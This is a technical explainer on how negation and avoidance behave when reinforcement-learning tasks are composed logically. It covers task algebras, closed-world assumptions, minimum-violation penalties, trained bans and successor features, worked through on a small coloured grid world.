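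The system first learns the universal and empty functions, which takes 19 million steps, and copies slices from them to make one function for each colour and each type of object. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, then turns instructions into expressions. The functions have names like "Symbol_3" that don't show what they mean, so the model has to identify them by trial and error. For each instruction it proposes ten expressions, and the agent tries each one in 100 episodes. If the agent succeeds in at least 92% of the episodes, the system keeps the expression as an example for later prompts. When two expressions work for the same instruction, it keeps the shorter one.

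The 162 instructions covered every colour and type, alone and in pairs. Going by the task grammar, 117 contain at least one "not", so this is a much broader test of negation than the video game. The system succeeded 92% of the time. A version that received the correct expressions from the start did no better, which suggests that the remaining failures came from the learned policies and chance, not the translation. Cohen and colleagues also trained a conventional agent that learned all the instructions directly, without composition. It reached about 80% after 21 million steps, the same number the composing system used, including its initial training.

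The researchers also trained the system on half of the tasks and tested it on the other 81. Its success rates on the two halves were very similar, while the conventional agent did much worse on the new half.

The choice of language model made a large difference. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the system did no better than the conventional agents. Many of the expressions it collected were inconsistent or needlessly complicated. For "a grey object or not a ball", for example, it kept the equivalent of "(ball and grey) or not ball", which is logically correct but confusing to learn from.

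A success rate of 92% here means the agent picked up an acceptable object 92% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that negation could also handle instructions like "Don't start the oven", but none of their 162 tasks has an instruction like that. Under the complement, the instruction means the run should end in some listed outcome other than starting the oven. If starting the oven ends the run, an agent that follows the instruction will leave it off. But if the run continues afterwards, the agent may switch the oven on whenever that is the quickest way to another listed outcome.

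## Listing the outcomes that "not" ranges over

The complement of "reach blue" sends the agent to red because the goal set contains only blue, red and green. Someone chose that list, or the agent built it up during training. A different list can change what "not blue" means. The meaning also depends on the universal and empty tasks, which set the highest and lowest reward for each ending.

### What a missing entry means

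Database researchers met the same problem in the 1970s. A timetable lists only the trains that run, and a traveller who finds no 3 a.m. train on it concludes that there isn't one. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called this the closed-world assumption, under which a program takes a basic fact to be false if it can't prove it from the database. Under the open-world assumption, a fact that can't be proved is treated as unknown. Imielinski (1999), in a review with the same title as Reiter's paper, calls the two readings equally reasonable. The choice depends on the list, since most people would read a timetable as closed, but a doctor should probably read a list of a patient's known allergies as open.

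*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) turned the closed reading into a rule that a program can run: conclude "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Suppose a database's only fact about the task "reach blue" is that blue is wanted. If a user asks whether red is wanted, the program fails to match red with blue, has no other facts to try, and concludes that red isn't wanted.

Clark showed that the rule gives only those negative conclusions that ordinary logic would also draw from a "completed" database. Here the completed database contains

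$$\text{wanted}(x) \leftrightarrow x = \text{blue}$$

together with the statement that blue, red and green are three different things. The original fact covered only one direction, that blue is wanted. The completion adds that nothing else is, although nobody wrote that down.

The closed reading can contradict the database. Suppose the database records that there is a stairwell at either D1 or G1, but not which. The program can't prove that the stairwell is at D1, so it treats that as false, and it does the same for G1. Reiter showed that this can't happen in databases made up only of plain facts and rules with a single conclusion. A task's list of wanted goals is that simple, so the danger is that the list is incomplete, not that the closed reading will contradict it.

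Task algebras use the closed reading for goals on the list. Since "reach blue" marks only blue as wanted, red and green count as unwanted, and the complement wants them both. Each task corresponds to a subset of the listed goals, as Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved, so neither "blue" nor "not blue" covers an ending outside the list:

| Reading | Red, on the list | A stairwell, not on the list |
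|---|---|---|
| Closed-world database: is it blue? | No | No |
| Open-world database: is it blue? | Unknown, unless a fact rules it out | Unknown |
| Task algebra: does "not blue" want it? | Yes | Neither wanted nor forbidden |

An agent following "not blue" has no reason to end its run in the stairwell, but it has no instruction to keep out either.

### A new stairwell

Suppose the building's owner later opens a stairwell at D1, one move from the start. Choosing "stay" there takes the agent downstairs and ends the run. The designer adds the stairwell to the goal set, so the universal task gives a reward of 2 for it and the empty task gives -0.1. "Reach blue" also gives -0.1, because nobody marked the stairwell as wanted.

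The complement therefore gives a reward of 2 - 0.1 + 0.1 = 2 for ending there. From the start state, the stairwell is now worth 1.9, compared with 1.8 for red and 1.7 for green, so the agent goes downstairs without being asked to.

Other expressions react differently:

| Expression | Goals before | Goals after | Best ending from the start, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | blue | blue | blue, 1.9 |
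| not blue | red, green | red, green, stairwell | stairwell, 1.9 |
| red or green | red, green | red, green | red, 1.8 |
| not (red or green) | blue | blue, stairwell | blue or stairwell, 1.9 |
| red and not blue | red | red | red, 1.8 |

"Not blue" and "red or green" were the same task on the old list but differ on the new one. A designer can tell which expressions will include an unlabelled goal by replacing every task name with "false". "Not blue" becomes "not false", which is true, so it includes the new goal. "Red and not blue" becomes "false and not false", which is false, so it excludes the new goal.

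In the four-room grid of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, only the bottom-right room is neither "top" nor "left". An unlabelled fifth goal would also count as neither. Eight of the 16 tasks reward reaching the bottom-right room, and all eight would then reward reaching the new goal too.

The agent's behavior also depends on what the program stores. If the program evaluated "not blue" once and saved the set {red, green}, opening the stairwell doesn't change what the agent does. If it saved the expression and re-evaluates it before each run, the agent goes downstairs. Tests run before the stairwell opened would not show this difference.

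### How the bounding tasks change "not"

Adding a task can also change the negation of an existing task, even if the list of goals stays the same. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define the universal task as giving, at each ending, the highest reward that any task in the family gives there, and the empty task as giving the lowest. Adding another task of the same kind makes no difference if every ending's reward is either 2 or -0.1, but it can change the negation if there are more than two possible rewards.

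In an example family of tasks, the universal task gives a reward of 10 at every ending and the empty task gives -0.1. One task in the family gives 1 at red and -0.1 at blue and green. Its negation gives 10 - 0.1 - 1 = 8.9 at red and 10 at the other two. Both the task and its negation therefore reward finishing at red.

This breaks the law of complements, which requires a task and its negation to share no goals and together cover every goal. At red, the reward for "the task and its negation" should be -0.1 but is 1, the smaller of 1 and 8.9, and the reward for "the task or its negation" should be 10 but is 8.9.

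An agent that follows this negation from the start state still ends in blue, for a return of 9.9. If someone adds an unrelated task that gives a reward of 100 at red, the universal task also gives 100 there, and the negation gives 100 - 0.1 - 1 = 98.9. The agent then walks to red, for a return of 98.7, even though the original task rewarded only red.

Nothing in the agent's learning would reveal the problem. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the formula for negating extended value functions needs only the first three conditions of the algebra, so it remains correct with any number of terminal rewards. The agent therefore finds the best policy for the negated task, even though the negation is no longer "not" in the usual sense.

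Nangue Tasse gives a more natural example in his thesis. A robot arm moves ten red and ten blue objects into and out of a bin and decides when to stop. One task is to pack all the red objects. If the reward for stopping rises from 0 to 1 as the bin gets closer to holding all of them, the negation rewards taking the red objects out. If the reward is 1 for all ten and 0 for anything less, the negation rewards stopping with any number of red objects except ten. With nine red objects in the bin, the agent should unload all nine under the first version but can stop at once under the second.

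Both versions of "not" satisfy "not not A is A" and turn "not (A or B)" into "not A and not B". Systems that keep these laws but may lose the law of complements are called De Morgan algebras. If a contradictory order tells the agent to pack and not pack the red objects, and to pack and not pack the blue ones, the graded version produces a bin with half of each. The two-valued version produces a task with no wanted outcome, which at least makes the mistake easier to notice.

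The bounding tasks can even change which objects a negation is about. In the same example, the negation of "leave either all or none of the red objects in the bin" is to leave exactly half of the red objects under one pair of bounds, but to leave all or none of the *blue* objects under another. One way to get the second result is to use "red task or blue task" as the upper bound and "red task and blue task" as the lower one. The rewards for these bounds are the larger and smaller of the two tasks' rewards, so they add up to the sum of both, and subtracting the red task's reward leaves the blue task's.

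The bounds also determine which events "not" can affect. A move has a reward of -0.1 in both bounding tasks, so it has the same reward in every negation. In Nangue Tasse's thesis, the bounds can differ at any step, not only at endings, which would let "not" apply to events along the way. But composing policies without further training still requires tasks that differ only in their goals.

The simplest way for a designer to keep "not" ordinary is to fix two terminal rewards for the whole family of tasks and reject any task that uses a third. Tasks can then no longer express preferences between acceptable endings.

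### Goals that the agent finds for itself

In the lifelong-learning setting of *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*, both the goals and the tasks accumulate over time. The agent faces a series of tasks and decides for itself whether it can solve each new one with what it already knows. Nangue Tasse's thesis sets out the algorithm, SOPGOL, which works as follows:

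1. For each task it has learned, the agent stores an extended value function and a row of ones and zeros. A one means that ending in that goal paid the top reward.
2. On a new task, it adds each terminal state it reaches to its list of goals and records a one or a zero for it.
3. It tries to write the new row as a logical expression in the old ones. For every goal with a one, it joins all the old tasks with "and", putting "not" before those with a zero there. It then joins the results with "or".
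4. If the expression reproduces the new row, the agent uses it. Otherwise, it learns a new value function, with the expression as a head start, and stores that too.

The agent therefore writes negations that no person has checked. Suppose it has already learned "reach blue" and meets a new task where red gives a reward of 2 and blue gives -0.1. If it compares the rows only on those two goals, "not blue" fits perfectly. That expression also implies a reward of 2 for green. If green actually gives -0.1, the agent finds out when it ends a run there, and it can then learn the task properly. An agent that is given "not blue" as an instruction and receives no rewards afterwards cannot correct this mistake.

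In one of the thesis experiments, a "not" covered too much. The agent had to pick up objects of three types and five colours, which makes 15 possible goals. It had learned three colours and "keys", but not "boxes" or "balls". When the new task was to pick up a yellow box, the best expression it found amounted to "yellow and not key", which also includes yellow balls. The agent detected the mismatch and learned a new value function, which did better than the expression alone. The averages come from only four runs, but the error follows from the logic of the expression.

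When the agent discovers a goal late, the rows for older tasks have no entry for it. Filling the gap with a zero keeps the agent from seeking the new goal under an old task, but it can make that task's negation wrong. Suppose the old task was "blue or green" and the agent learned it before ever reaching green. With a zero for green, the stored task looks like "blue", so its negation counts green as a wanted goal, even though green was also a goal of the original task.

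If the gap is filled with a one instead, an agent given the negated task does not pursue the new goal, but an agent given the original task does. No single default is cautious for both a task and its negation, because negation always swaps ones and zeros.

The open-world reading suggests a third entry, "unknown", which "not" leaves unchanged. In the coloured world, a reward of 0.95 behaves this way, because it lies halfway between 2 and -0.1 and its complement is 2 - 0.1 - 0.95 = 0.95. If every task gave 0.95 for the stairwell, "not blue" would value it at 0.85 from the start, and the agent would go to red as before. This works only when a wanted goal is reasonably close. Finishing in a wanted goal earns just 1.05 more, so if the nearest one were at least 11 moves farther away than the stairwell, the agent would finish in the stairwell instead.

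### Ways to handle outcomes that nobody listed

The most direct remedy is to name what is allowed. "Red or green" keeps its meaning when the stairwell opens, but the agent gets 1.8 instead of 1.9 because the task ignores a new ending that might have been acceptable. The loss would be larger if someone later closed off both red and green, because the agent would have no wanted goal left even if the stairwell were fine.

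A list of allowed goals can also be long. In the 40-goal version of the four-room grid, banning one goal this way means naming the other 39. A shorter form limits the "not" to a known category, as in "a coloured cell and not blue". This expression excludes the stairwell, which isn't a coloured cell, but would include a new purple cell. Somebody still has to label each new goal as coloured or not, and if the stairwell were wrongly labelled as coloured, the expression would include it again.

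A list of banned outcomes makes more sense when most new outcomes are harmless. A toy-sorting agent that must not pick up blue toys should probably accept a new orange toy without waiting for an updated list. It is riskier for a hospital robot to treat an unfamiliar door as permitted just because the door isn't on the list.

Designers can also treat unknown outcomes as forbidden, but the program should remove them only after working out the complete expression. Marking the stairwell as unwanted in "reach blue" made it a wanted outcome under "not blue". Working out "not blue" first gives {red, green, stairwell}, and removing the unknown goal then leaves {red, green}.

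Removing the stairwell from the set only makes it unwanted, so the agent still gets a reward of -0.1 for ending there. If red and green are both out of reach, the agent will end its run in blue or the stairwell, whichever is closer, because wandering would reduce its total reward further. A ban needs a larger penalty or a rule that blocks the action.

This remedy also makes the agent less useful in unfamiliar places. In a new building, every outcome might be unknown, which would leave "not blue" with no goals. The program must also recognise unknown outcomes. This is easy with a table of goals, but a neural network will produce a value for a picture of any object, including one it has never seen, so the check has to be separate from the values.

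The third option is to ask a person, who may know that the stairwell leads to a locked basement. The number of questions depends on what the person has to label. With 40 goals, SOPGOL stores between 6 and 40 tasks, depending on the order in which they arrive. Labelling one new goal for every stored task would take 6 to 40 answers. Asking only about the current instruction takes one answer, but the agent has to ask again for the next instruction.

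Waiting for the answer also lowers the agent's return. The stairwell improves the return by at most 0.1, which the agent loses by standing still for one step. An agent at the start should therefore walk to red and leave the question for later. If red and green were 30 moves away, asking would be worth a short wait. In general, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change where the agent goes and the gain would exceed the penalty for the delay.

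All three remedies restrict only where a run may end. An agent told "red or green" still walks through blue, because that is the shortest way to red. Applying a list of allowed labels to the whole route requires a different method, such as choosing minimum-violation paths, where every label the designer didn't request counts as bad.

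## Making the agent avoid a place on the way to its goal

Leahy and colleagues keep an agent off blue on its way to red by making the reward depend on the agent's route as well as where it ends up. They keep enough of the task algebra that a designer can still switch a ban on or off without retraining the agent.

Leahy and colleagues' waste truck needs such a switch because it must stay out of residential zones only when it carries hazardous waste. It collects from residential and commercial zones and delivers to plants that process trash, recycling, hazardous waste or some mixture of these. Training a separate policy for each destination would take one for each pick-up area and two for each plant, one that avoids residential zones and one that doesn't. With 20 areas and 5 plants, that makes 30. Leahy and colleagues need six, one for each of the five types of zone and one for keeping out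 of residential zones. The designer joins the sixth to the others with "and" only when the load is hazardous.

The designer could instead add "is carrying hazardous waste" to the state and forbid residential zones whenever it is true. But each such condition doubles the number of states. The coloured world would grow from 11 states to 22 with one condition, and to 11,264 with ten.

### Three kinds of path

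In this scheme, some cells carry labels, such as "blue" or "residential". A run records a label when the agent enters a labelled region, and records nothing more until the label changes. A truck that drives down ten residential streets in a row records "residential" once, the same as a truck that only crosses one corner of the district.

Leahy and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path to a wanted goal:

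- A pure path registers no label except the one at the end.
- A minimum-violation path registers as few other labels as possible, when there is no pure path.
- A prioritised-safety path never enters the regions that the designer has forbidden. Among the paths that manage this, it registers the fewest labels.

In the coloured world, the detour to red is a pure path because D1 to D5 are all plain. Suppose D2 and D4 were purple instead. The detour would then pass through purple twice, while the short way would pass through blue once, so the short way would be the minimum-violation path. But if the designer had forbidden blue, the detour would be the prioritised-safety path.

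A minimum-violation agent counts every label outside its goal as a violation, even if nobody asked it to avoid that label, and treats all violations as equally undesirable. This is a sensible default when the designer doesn't yet know which labels will matter, but it means the agent tries as hard to avoid a doormat as a chemical spill.

### Making the detour worthwhile

The agent learns these paths from a series of penalties, each a fixed multiple of the one before. In the last column, the multiplier is 10.

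| Event | Size of the penalty | With multiplier 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | step | -0.1 |
| Passing through a labelled cell ("bad step") | multiplier × step | -1 |
| Passing through a forbidden cell ("worst step") | multiplier² × step | -10 |
| Ending in the intended goal when the task doesn't want it | multiplier² × step | -10 |
| Ending anywhere other than the intended goal | multiplier³ × step | -100 |

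"Intended goal" has the same meaning as in an extended value function. Entering the intended goal itself costs only an ordinary step. A run that ends in a wanted goal therefore returns

$$2 - 0.1\,(n_{\text{ordinary}} + 10\,n_{\text{bad}} + 100\,n_{\text{worst}})$$

where each $n$ counts the steps of that type.

On the original map, "reach red" now sends the agent round the detour, without the designer having to mention blue. Going through blue takes one bad step and one ordinary step, for a return of 0.9, while the detour takes six ordinary steps, for a return of 1.4.

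The multiplier must be at least as large as the number of moves in the longest detour the agent could need. Each pair of goals has a shortest route that enters as few unwanted regions as possible, and the longest detour is the longest of these routes. On the original map, that is the nine-move trip from green to red avoiding blue, so a multiplier of 10 is enough. Nine ordinary steps carry a total penalty of 0.9, less than the penalty for a single bad step, so a path without bad steps always beats a path that includes one. By the same comparison, a route made entirely of bad steps still carries a smaller penalty than one worst step.

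A learning agent doesn't know the longest detour in advance. Leahy and colleagues suggest estimating it from experience or choosing a very large number, although large penalties slow learning. They also report that smaller multipliers often work in practice, but these carry a risk. If building work in the coloured world lengthened the detour to 12 moves, the detour would return 0.8, and an agent with a multiplier of 10 would go back to walking through blue.

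The published reward function and the proof apply the bad-step penalty differently, which matters for implementation. The reward function applies it to every move that doesn't enter the intended goal. Taken literally, that would lower the return from the detour to -3.1 and send the agent through blue again. The proof applies it only to moves that enter labelled cells, and this version produces the intended paths.

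### "Not" under minimum violation

Minimum violation keeps the algebra's formula for "not", but the empty task now has to give -10 for every ending, because that is the new low reward. From the start of the original map, the extended values are:

| Task | Aiming for blue | Aiming for red | Aiming for green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Empty | -10.1 | -10.6 | -10.3 |
| Reach blue | 1.9 | -10.6 | -10.3 |
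| Not blue | -10.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The agent walks to green and never touches blue. Under the original rewards, the same instruction led it through blue to red. A designer who tried only this example might conclude that "not blue" now forbids the agent from touching blue.

On the version of the map with purple cells, the agent goes through blue even though the instruction is "red and not blue". The short way still returns 0.9, while the detour now has four ordinary steps and two bad ones, for a return of -0.4.

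Adding "and not blue" to "red" made no difference, because the agent receives a penalty of 1 for entering blue on the way to red in every task, including "reach blue" and its negation. As in the original algebra, the formula can change which goal the agent chooses but not the route to it.

### A larger penalty for one label

To forbid blue in particular, the designer has to train "not blue" as a task of its own, with a worst step for entering blue. The two reward functions compare as follows:

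| Event | "Blue" | "Not blue", trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Entering blue on the way to another goal | -1 | -10 |
| Entering some other labelled cell on the way | -1 | -1 |
| Ending in blue, as intended | 2 | -10 |
| Ending in another goal, as intended | -10 | 2 |
| Ending somewhere unintended | -100 | -100 |
| Any other move | -0.1 | -0.1 |

The agent then combines this ban with "reach red" in the usual way, taking the smaller of the two values for each action. These are the values at the start of the map with purple cells, when the agent is aiming for red:

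| First move | Reach red | Not blue | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, onto blue | 0.9 | -8.1 | -8.1 |
| Up, onto D1 | 0.7 | -0.4 | -0.4 |
| Stay | 0.8 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Left, onto G1 | 0.7 | -0.6 | -0.6 |

This time the agent goes up and completes the detour, crossing purple twice to keep off blue. The ban also works when the designer adds it to a goal the agent learned separately, which is what the truck needs.

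The agent will still accept this penalty if every alternative is worse. Suppose again that someone blocks G1 and D1, so that blue is the only way out of the start. By definition, there is then no prioritised-safety path to red. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the same work, write that prioritised safety may mean giving up the goal in such cases. With these rewards, however, the agent walks through blue, because crossing it to red returns -8.1, stopping in blue is worse, and standing still loses 0.1 per step for ever. A designer who would rather have the truck stop and wait for help needs a separate rule that blocks the move.

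### What the stronger ban requires

Each ban must be trained separately. Under minimum violation, the crossing penalties are the same in every task, so the two-function method of Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof should still apply. The method doesn't extend to trained bans, because its proof holds only for tasks that are identical except for the reward for ending. A designer who wants both the method and trained bans would need the universal and empty functions plus one more for each ban.

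Trained bans also restrict how the designer can write an instruction. The agent no longer has a "not" for any expression, only a ready-made "not" for particular tasks. The designer therefore has to rewrite the instruction so that "not" appears only in front of single tasks, which logicians call negation normal form. For example, "not (blue or purple)" becomes "not blue and not purple". Every expression has such a form, so in principle the designer can still express the same instructions.

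According to the 2023 version, joining two bans with "and" makes the agent avoid everything that either ban covers, while joining them with "or" makes it avoid only what both cover. "Not blue or not purple" therefore forbids only cells that are both blue and purple, so it forbids nothing on a map where every cell has at most one colour.

### When two bans disagree

Joining two separately trained bans with "and" can leave the agent stuck. In a grid that Leahy and colleagues built to show this, the agent had to reach a cell labelled both A and B without entering regions C or D. From some cells, every route crossed C, D or a third region, E, so the right choice was to go through E. A minimum-violation agent went through D, while an agent with separate bans on C and D stepped back and forth without arriving, which the researchers call "chattering".

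A third version of the coloured world shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose someone knocks through the wall between D1 and D5 and paints the new cell purple. D2 and D4 are plain again, but D3 is orange. There are now three sensible routes to red, and each crosses one label:

| Route from the start | Moves | Return at one bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Through blue | 2 | 0.9 |
| Through purple | 4 | 0.7 |
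| Through orange | 6 | 0.5 |

The instruction is "red and not blue and not purple", so the agent should go through orange. But an agent trained only on "not blue" learns to go through purple, the shorter of its two remaining routes, and one trained only on "not purple" learns to go through blue.

The combined agent starts by going up to D1, since stepping onto blue is worth -8.1 under the ban on blue. At D1 it finds these values for reaching red:

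| Action at D1 | Not blue | Not purple | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, onto purple | 0.8 | -8.2 | -8.2 |
| Up, towards orange | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Down, back to the start | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Stay | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The values for "reach red" are never smaller than both of these, so they don't affect the result. "Stay" has the highest value in the last column, so the agent stays, and because its position hasn't changed, it stays again.

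Waiting has a value of 0.7 under both bans. The value in the "not blue" column is based on the agent going through purple on its next move, while the one in the "not purple" column is based on it going back and crossing blue. Each plan breaks the other ban, so the agent can never carry out either. It loses 0.1 with every step, but this doesn't make it move, because the stored values don't depend on how long it has already waited.

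One remedy is to train a single ban on blue and purple together. At D1, going up is then worth 0.6 and staying only 0.5, so the agent continues through orange and gets 0.5 from the start. In the grid with regions C, D and E, a joint ban likewise sent the agent through E. But the designer has to know in advance which bans may occur together, and five labels allow 31 bans. A ban that always applies is simpler, because the designer can build it into the training of every task.

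Another remedy is to store more routes. Leahy and colleagues add an input to the extended value function, a set of regions that the agent may cross at a lighter penalty. Suppose the agent has also learned a version of each ban in which orange carries the same penalty as a plain cell. The orange route then returns 1.4, more than the purple route under "not blue" or the blue route under "not purple". It is now the best route under both bans, so the agent moves on. With five coloured goals, storing a version for every possible set of regions would take 32 times as much memory, so this remedy suits places where the designer knows that only a few crossings will be needed.

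Neither remedy guarantees that the agent reaches its goal if every route crosses a forbidden region. But Leahy and colleagues found that separate bans often work together, and they had to choose their grid carefully to produce the loop. A designer can check for the problem before deployment, at least on a small map, by running the agent under each pair of bans from every starting cell.

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can also put off its goal for ever with only one value function. The paper's values record only whether the agent can still satisfy a rule, with no penalty for taking longer. In its smallest example, an agent must eventually get from state 0 to state 1, which it can do in one step at any time. Waiting therefore has the same value as going, and an agent that picks any highest-valued action may wait for ever. The paper's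 solution is a policy with a memory, which works out the shortest time in which the agent can get the best score and holds it to that deadline. A penalty for each step also fixes this simple case, but it can't fix the disagreement between bans, since the agent at D1 already had a step penalty.

### What the experiments measured

Leahy and colleagues demonstrated the method in three environments: a small grid in which they computed exact values, the video game from the original algebra's experiments, and a 3D physics simulation with continuous movement. In the simulation, an agent can push in any direction with any force, so it can't compare the values of every possible action. For "and" and "or", it compares only the actions that its two policies recommend and takes one of them. "Not" has no such shortcut, so the researchers trained every negated task separately, even for minimum violation.

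Penalties made learning harder. An inexperienced agent blunders into labelled cells all the time, so its early rewards are very negative, and it may need to plan far ahead to find a clean route. In the video game, the researchers therefore trained in stages:

1. The agent learned to reach objects without penalties, in about a million steps.
2. They added the penalties and trained for up to another million steps.
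3. They trained for a further 20,000 to 60,000 steps on tightly packed objects, because random layouts rarely produced any.

Training in the physics simulation took up to 4 million steps on random layouts, plus a million on the layout in the demonstration. Introducing the penalties gradually didn't seem to help there.

The results are mostly pictures of policies and paths, which show agents going around unwanted objects that agents using the original algebra would have walked through. For the two environments with neural networks, the researchers picked the best policies from four training runs, and they don't report how often an agent reached its goal or entered a forbidden region. The proofs cover only exact values and deterministic transitions, so neither they nor the experiments establish how reliably a trained agent obeys a ban.

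They also estimated the training needed to cover all combinations of a growing number of tasks, multiplying the number of policies by the time it takes to train one. By this estimate, even learning every possible ban in advance would take far less training than learning every combined task directly. The actual gap should also be large, because the number of combined tasks grows much faster than the number of bans.

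### Later measurements and alternatives

*Comp-LTL* (Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy, 2024) provides some of the missing measurements. It uses minimum-violation policies as building blocks for longer missions in the video game, where touching the wrong object can ruin the plan. Training each of these policies took about 3.3 days, compared with 2.5 days under the original algebra, an average increase of 32%.

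They then ran four missions and counted the objects an agent touched without being asked to. The agent touched none with the minimum-violation policies, one with policies from the original algebra, and three with reward machines, which train a new policy for each mission. Only the minimum-violation agent completed all four missions. One mission was to reach something blue without touching a square. The agent with the original policies touched no square, but it never reached anything blue either, so counting violations alone would have made it look successful. Four missions are too few to estimate a failure rate, and none of these policies had a trained ban.

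Other researchers have moved the ban out of the reward. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) treats "avoid" as a hard constraint during training and lets the agent switch to another subgoal if it can't satisfy the current one. In the navigation tests of *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025), two simpler measures, reward shaping and ending the run at the first violation, did not reliably keep agents out of obstacle regions. Those tests did not include the penalty ladder, so they don't show that it would fail too.

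Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*, train two policies for every goal. The first takes the shortest route, and the second avoids every labelled region on the way. The agent follows the first policy until its next step would enter a forbidden place, then switches to the second. To prevent loops, it also records the states it has visited and switches if it returns to one.

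In a building with nine rooms, the agent had to reach one corner while avoiding another. The safe policy took 30 steps because it also went around a permitted room. The combination took 28, and the best possible route took 25. The agent switches only at the last moment, so it can walk some way towards a forbidden region before turning away.

The method has a more serious limit when a wanted region touches a forbidden one. During safe training, Chen and colleagues treat connected regions as a single island and let the agent move freely inside it, so it never learns to avoid one part on the way to another. They advise designers to leave unlabelled space between regions, but the coloured world has none between blue and red.

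## Avoidance by negative reward weights

Leahy and colleagues train a separate ban for each place that a designer might want to forbid. Another approach needs less training. It gives "entering blue" its own reward weight, which the designer can change at any time. A positive weight rewards the agent for entering blue, zero makes it indifferent, and a negative weight penalises it. Changing the weight requires no further training, because the agent only re-evaluates policies it already has. However, the agent may calculate the exact penalty for crossing blue and still have no policy that goes round it.

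### Counting events

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, treat the reward for each step as a weighted sum of features. A feature is a number that records an event, such as picking up a hat, and its weight is the reward for that event:

$$r(s,a,s') = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a,s')$$

In the coloured world, one feature can count ordinary steps and another can count entries into blue. Three more record whether the run ended in blue, red or green. The entry feature matters most, because weights on endings alone can't keep the agent from crossing blue.

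The weights in this section are -0.1 for each ordinary step, -1 for each entry into blue and 2 for ending in red. Ending in blue or green has a weight of 0, instead of the usual -0.1.

The successor features of a policy are the feature totals that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy from then on:

$$\psi^{\pi}_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_{i,t}\right]$$

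Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The coloured world has no discount, so these totals are simple counts. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding up gives the value of the policy:

$$Q^{\pi}_{w}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\psi^{\pi}_i(s,a)$$

Suppose the agent knows three policies, which are the shortest ways to red, blue and green. From the start, their totals and values are:

| Known policy | Steps | Entries into blue | Ends in | Value |
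|---|---|---|---|---|
| To red | 2 | 1 | red | 0.8 |
| To blue | 1 | 1 | blue | -1.1 |
| To green | 3 | 0 | green | -0.3 |

If the designer changes the weight for entering blue from -1 to -3, the value of the red policy drops to -1.2. The agent can calculate this new value without taking a step.

An agent can learn successor features with the same methods it uses for ordinary values, since each feature takes the place of the reward. Barreto and colleagues also show that the rewards of the training tasks can serve as the features, so nobody has to design features by hand. A policy's successor features are then its Q-values on each of those tasks.

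The training tasks limit what a designer can forbid. In one experiment, they always gave the third and fourth types of object the same reward, so no weights could express "the third type but not the fourth". This lowered the agent's reward on some tasks, though the overall effect was small.

### Choosing among known policies

Generalised policy improvement (GPI) combines the known policies. For every action, the agent calculates what it would get by taking that action once and then following each known policy in turn. It takes the action with the highest result:

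$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}_{w}(s,a)$$

The agent repeats this at every step, so it can begin with one policy and switch to another. It may also take an action that none of the known policies would take in that state.

The combined policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as every known policy, from every state:

$$Q^{\pi}_{w}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}_{w}(s,a)$$

To see why, suppose the agent has just taken an action because following the red policy afterwards would give 0.8. At the next state, it can still follow the red policy for 0.8. It will switch only if another choice is at least as good, so switching never lowers the return it can count on. The published proof uses a discount factor below 1 to stop the agent from putting off the reward for ever. In the coloured world, the penalty for each step has the same effect.

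GPI takes the larger of two values, and some real policy always achieves that value. This is an advantage over combining separately trained bans, where the agent took the smaller value and could get stuck between two plans, each of which obeyed one ban and broke the other.

The guarantee covers the return but not the number of violations. With a weight of -1, the combined policy enters blue once on its way to red, although the known green policy never enters blue.

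Errors in the learned values also weaken the guarantee. If every value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the combined policy may fall short of the best known one by up to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9, errors of 0.05 could reduce the return by as much as 1.

Barreto and colleagues also give a limit on how far the combined policy can fall below the best possible one. With exact values, the gap is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest difference, at any step, between the new reward and the closest reward the agent trained on. If no training task penalised blue, a weight of -1 makes this difference at least 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is then at least 20, which would be too loose to help a designer in a world where the best return is about 2. A larger penalty loosens the limit further.

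### Walking minus grasping

The option keyboard of Barreto and colleagues applies the same calculation to skills. In their example of walking minus grasping, the agent subtracts each skill's grasping total from its walking total. Suppose, for illustration, that the walking skill gives a total of 10 for walking and 2 for grasping, because the robot tends to grab things on its way. The grasping skill gives 4 for walking and 5 for grasping. Walking minus grasping is then 8 for the first skill and -1 for the second, so the agent mostly follows the walking skill. It will avoid a grasp if a single different action would prevent it. But if preventing it takes several unfamiliar actions in a row, the agent may still grasp things, because it has never learned to walk without doing so.

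An agent can satisfy a negative weight more easily when it already knows an opposite behaviour. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to move in three directions, 120 degrees apart. If the first direction is east, a weight of -1 on eastward speed rewards the robot for moving west, and both of the other skills already take it partly west. The robot could combine the three skills to travel in directions it had not practised. Grasping has no such opposite, since there are many ways not to grasp something and the agent may have practised none of them.

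Their other experiment tested negative weights on things to collect. An agent in a grid world had to keep two nutrients within set ranges by eating three types of food, each with different amounts of the nutrients. It learned a separate skill for seeking each nutrient. A second learner then chose among eight combinations of weights, in which each nutrient was weighted -1, 0 or 1 but not both were 0. The agent learned to manage its nutrients better than one that could use only the two original skills, even in a setting where those skills alone were of little use.

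The published learning curves show reward, but not how often the agent ate something it was trying to avoid. The second learner, not a designer, chose the weights to keep the nutrients in range. It could choose new ones after each meal, so "avoid this nutrient" might last only until the next piece of food.

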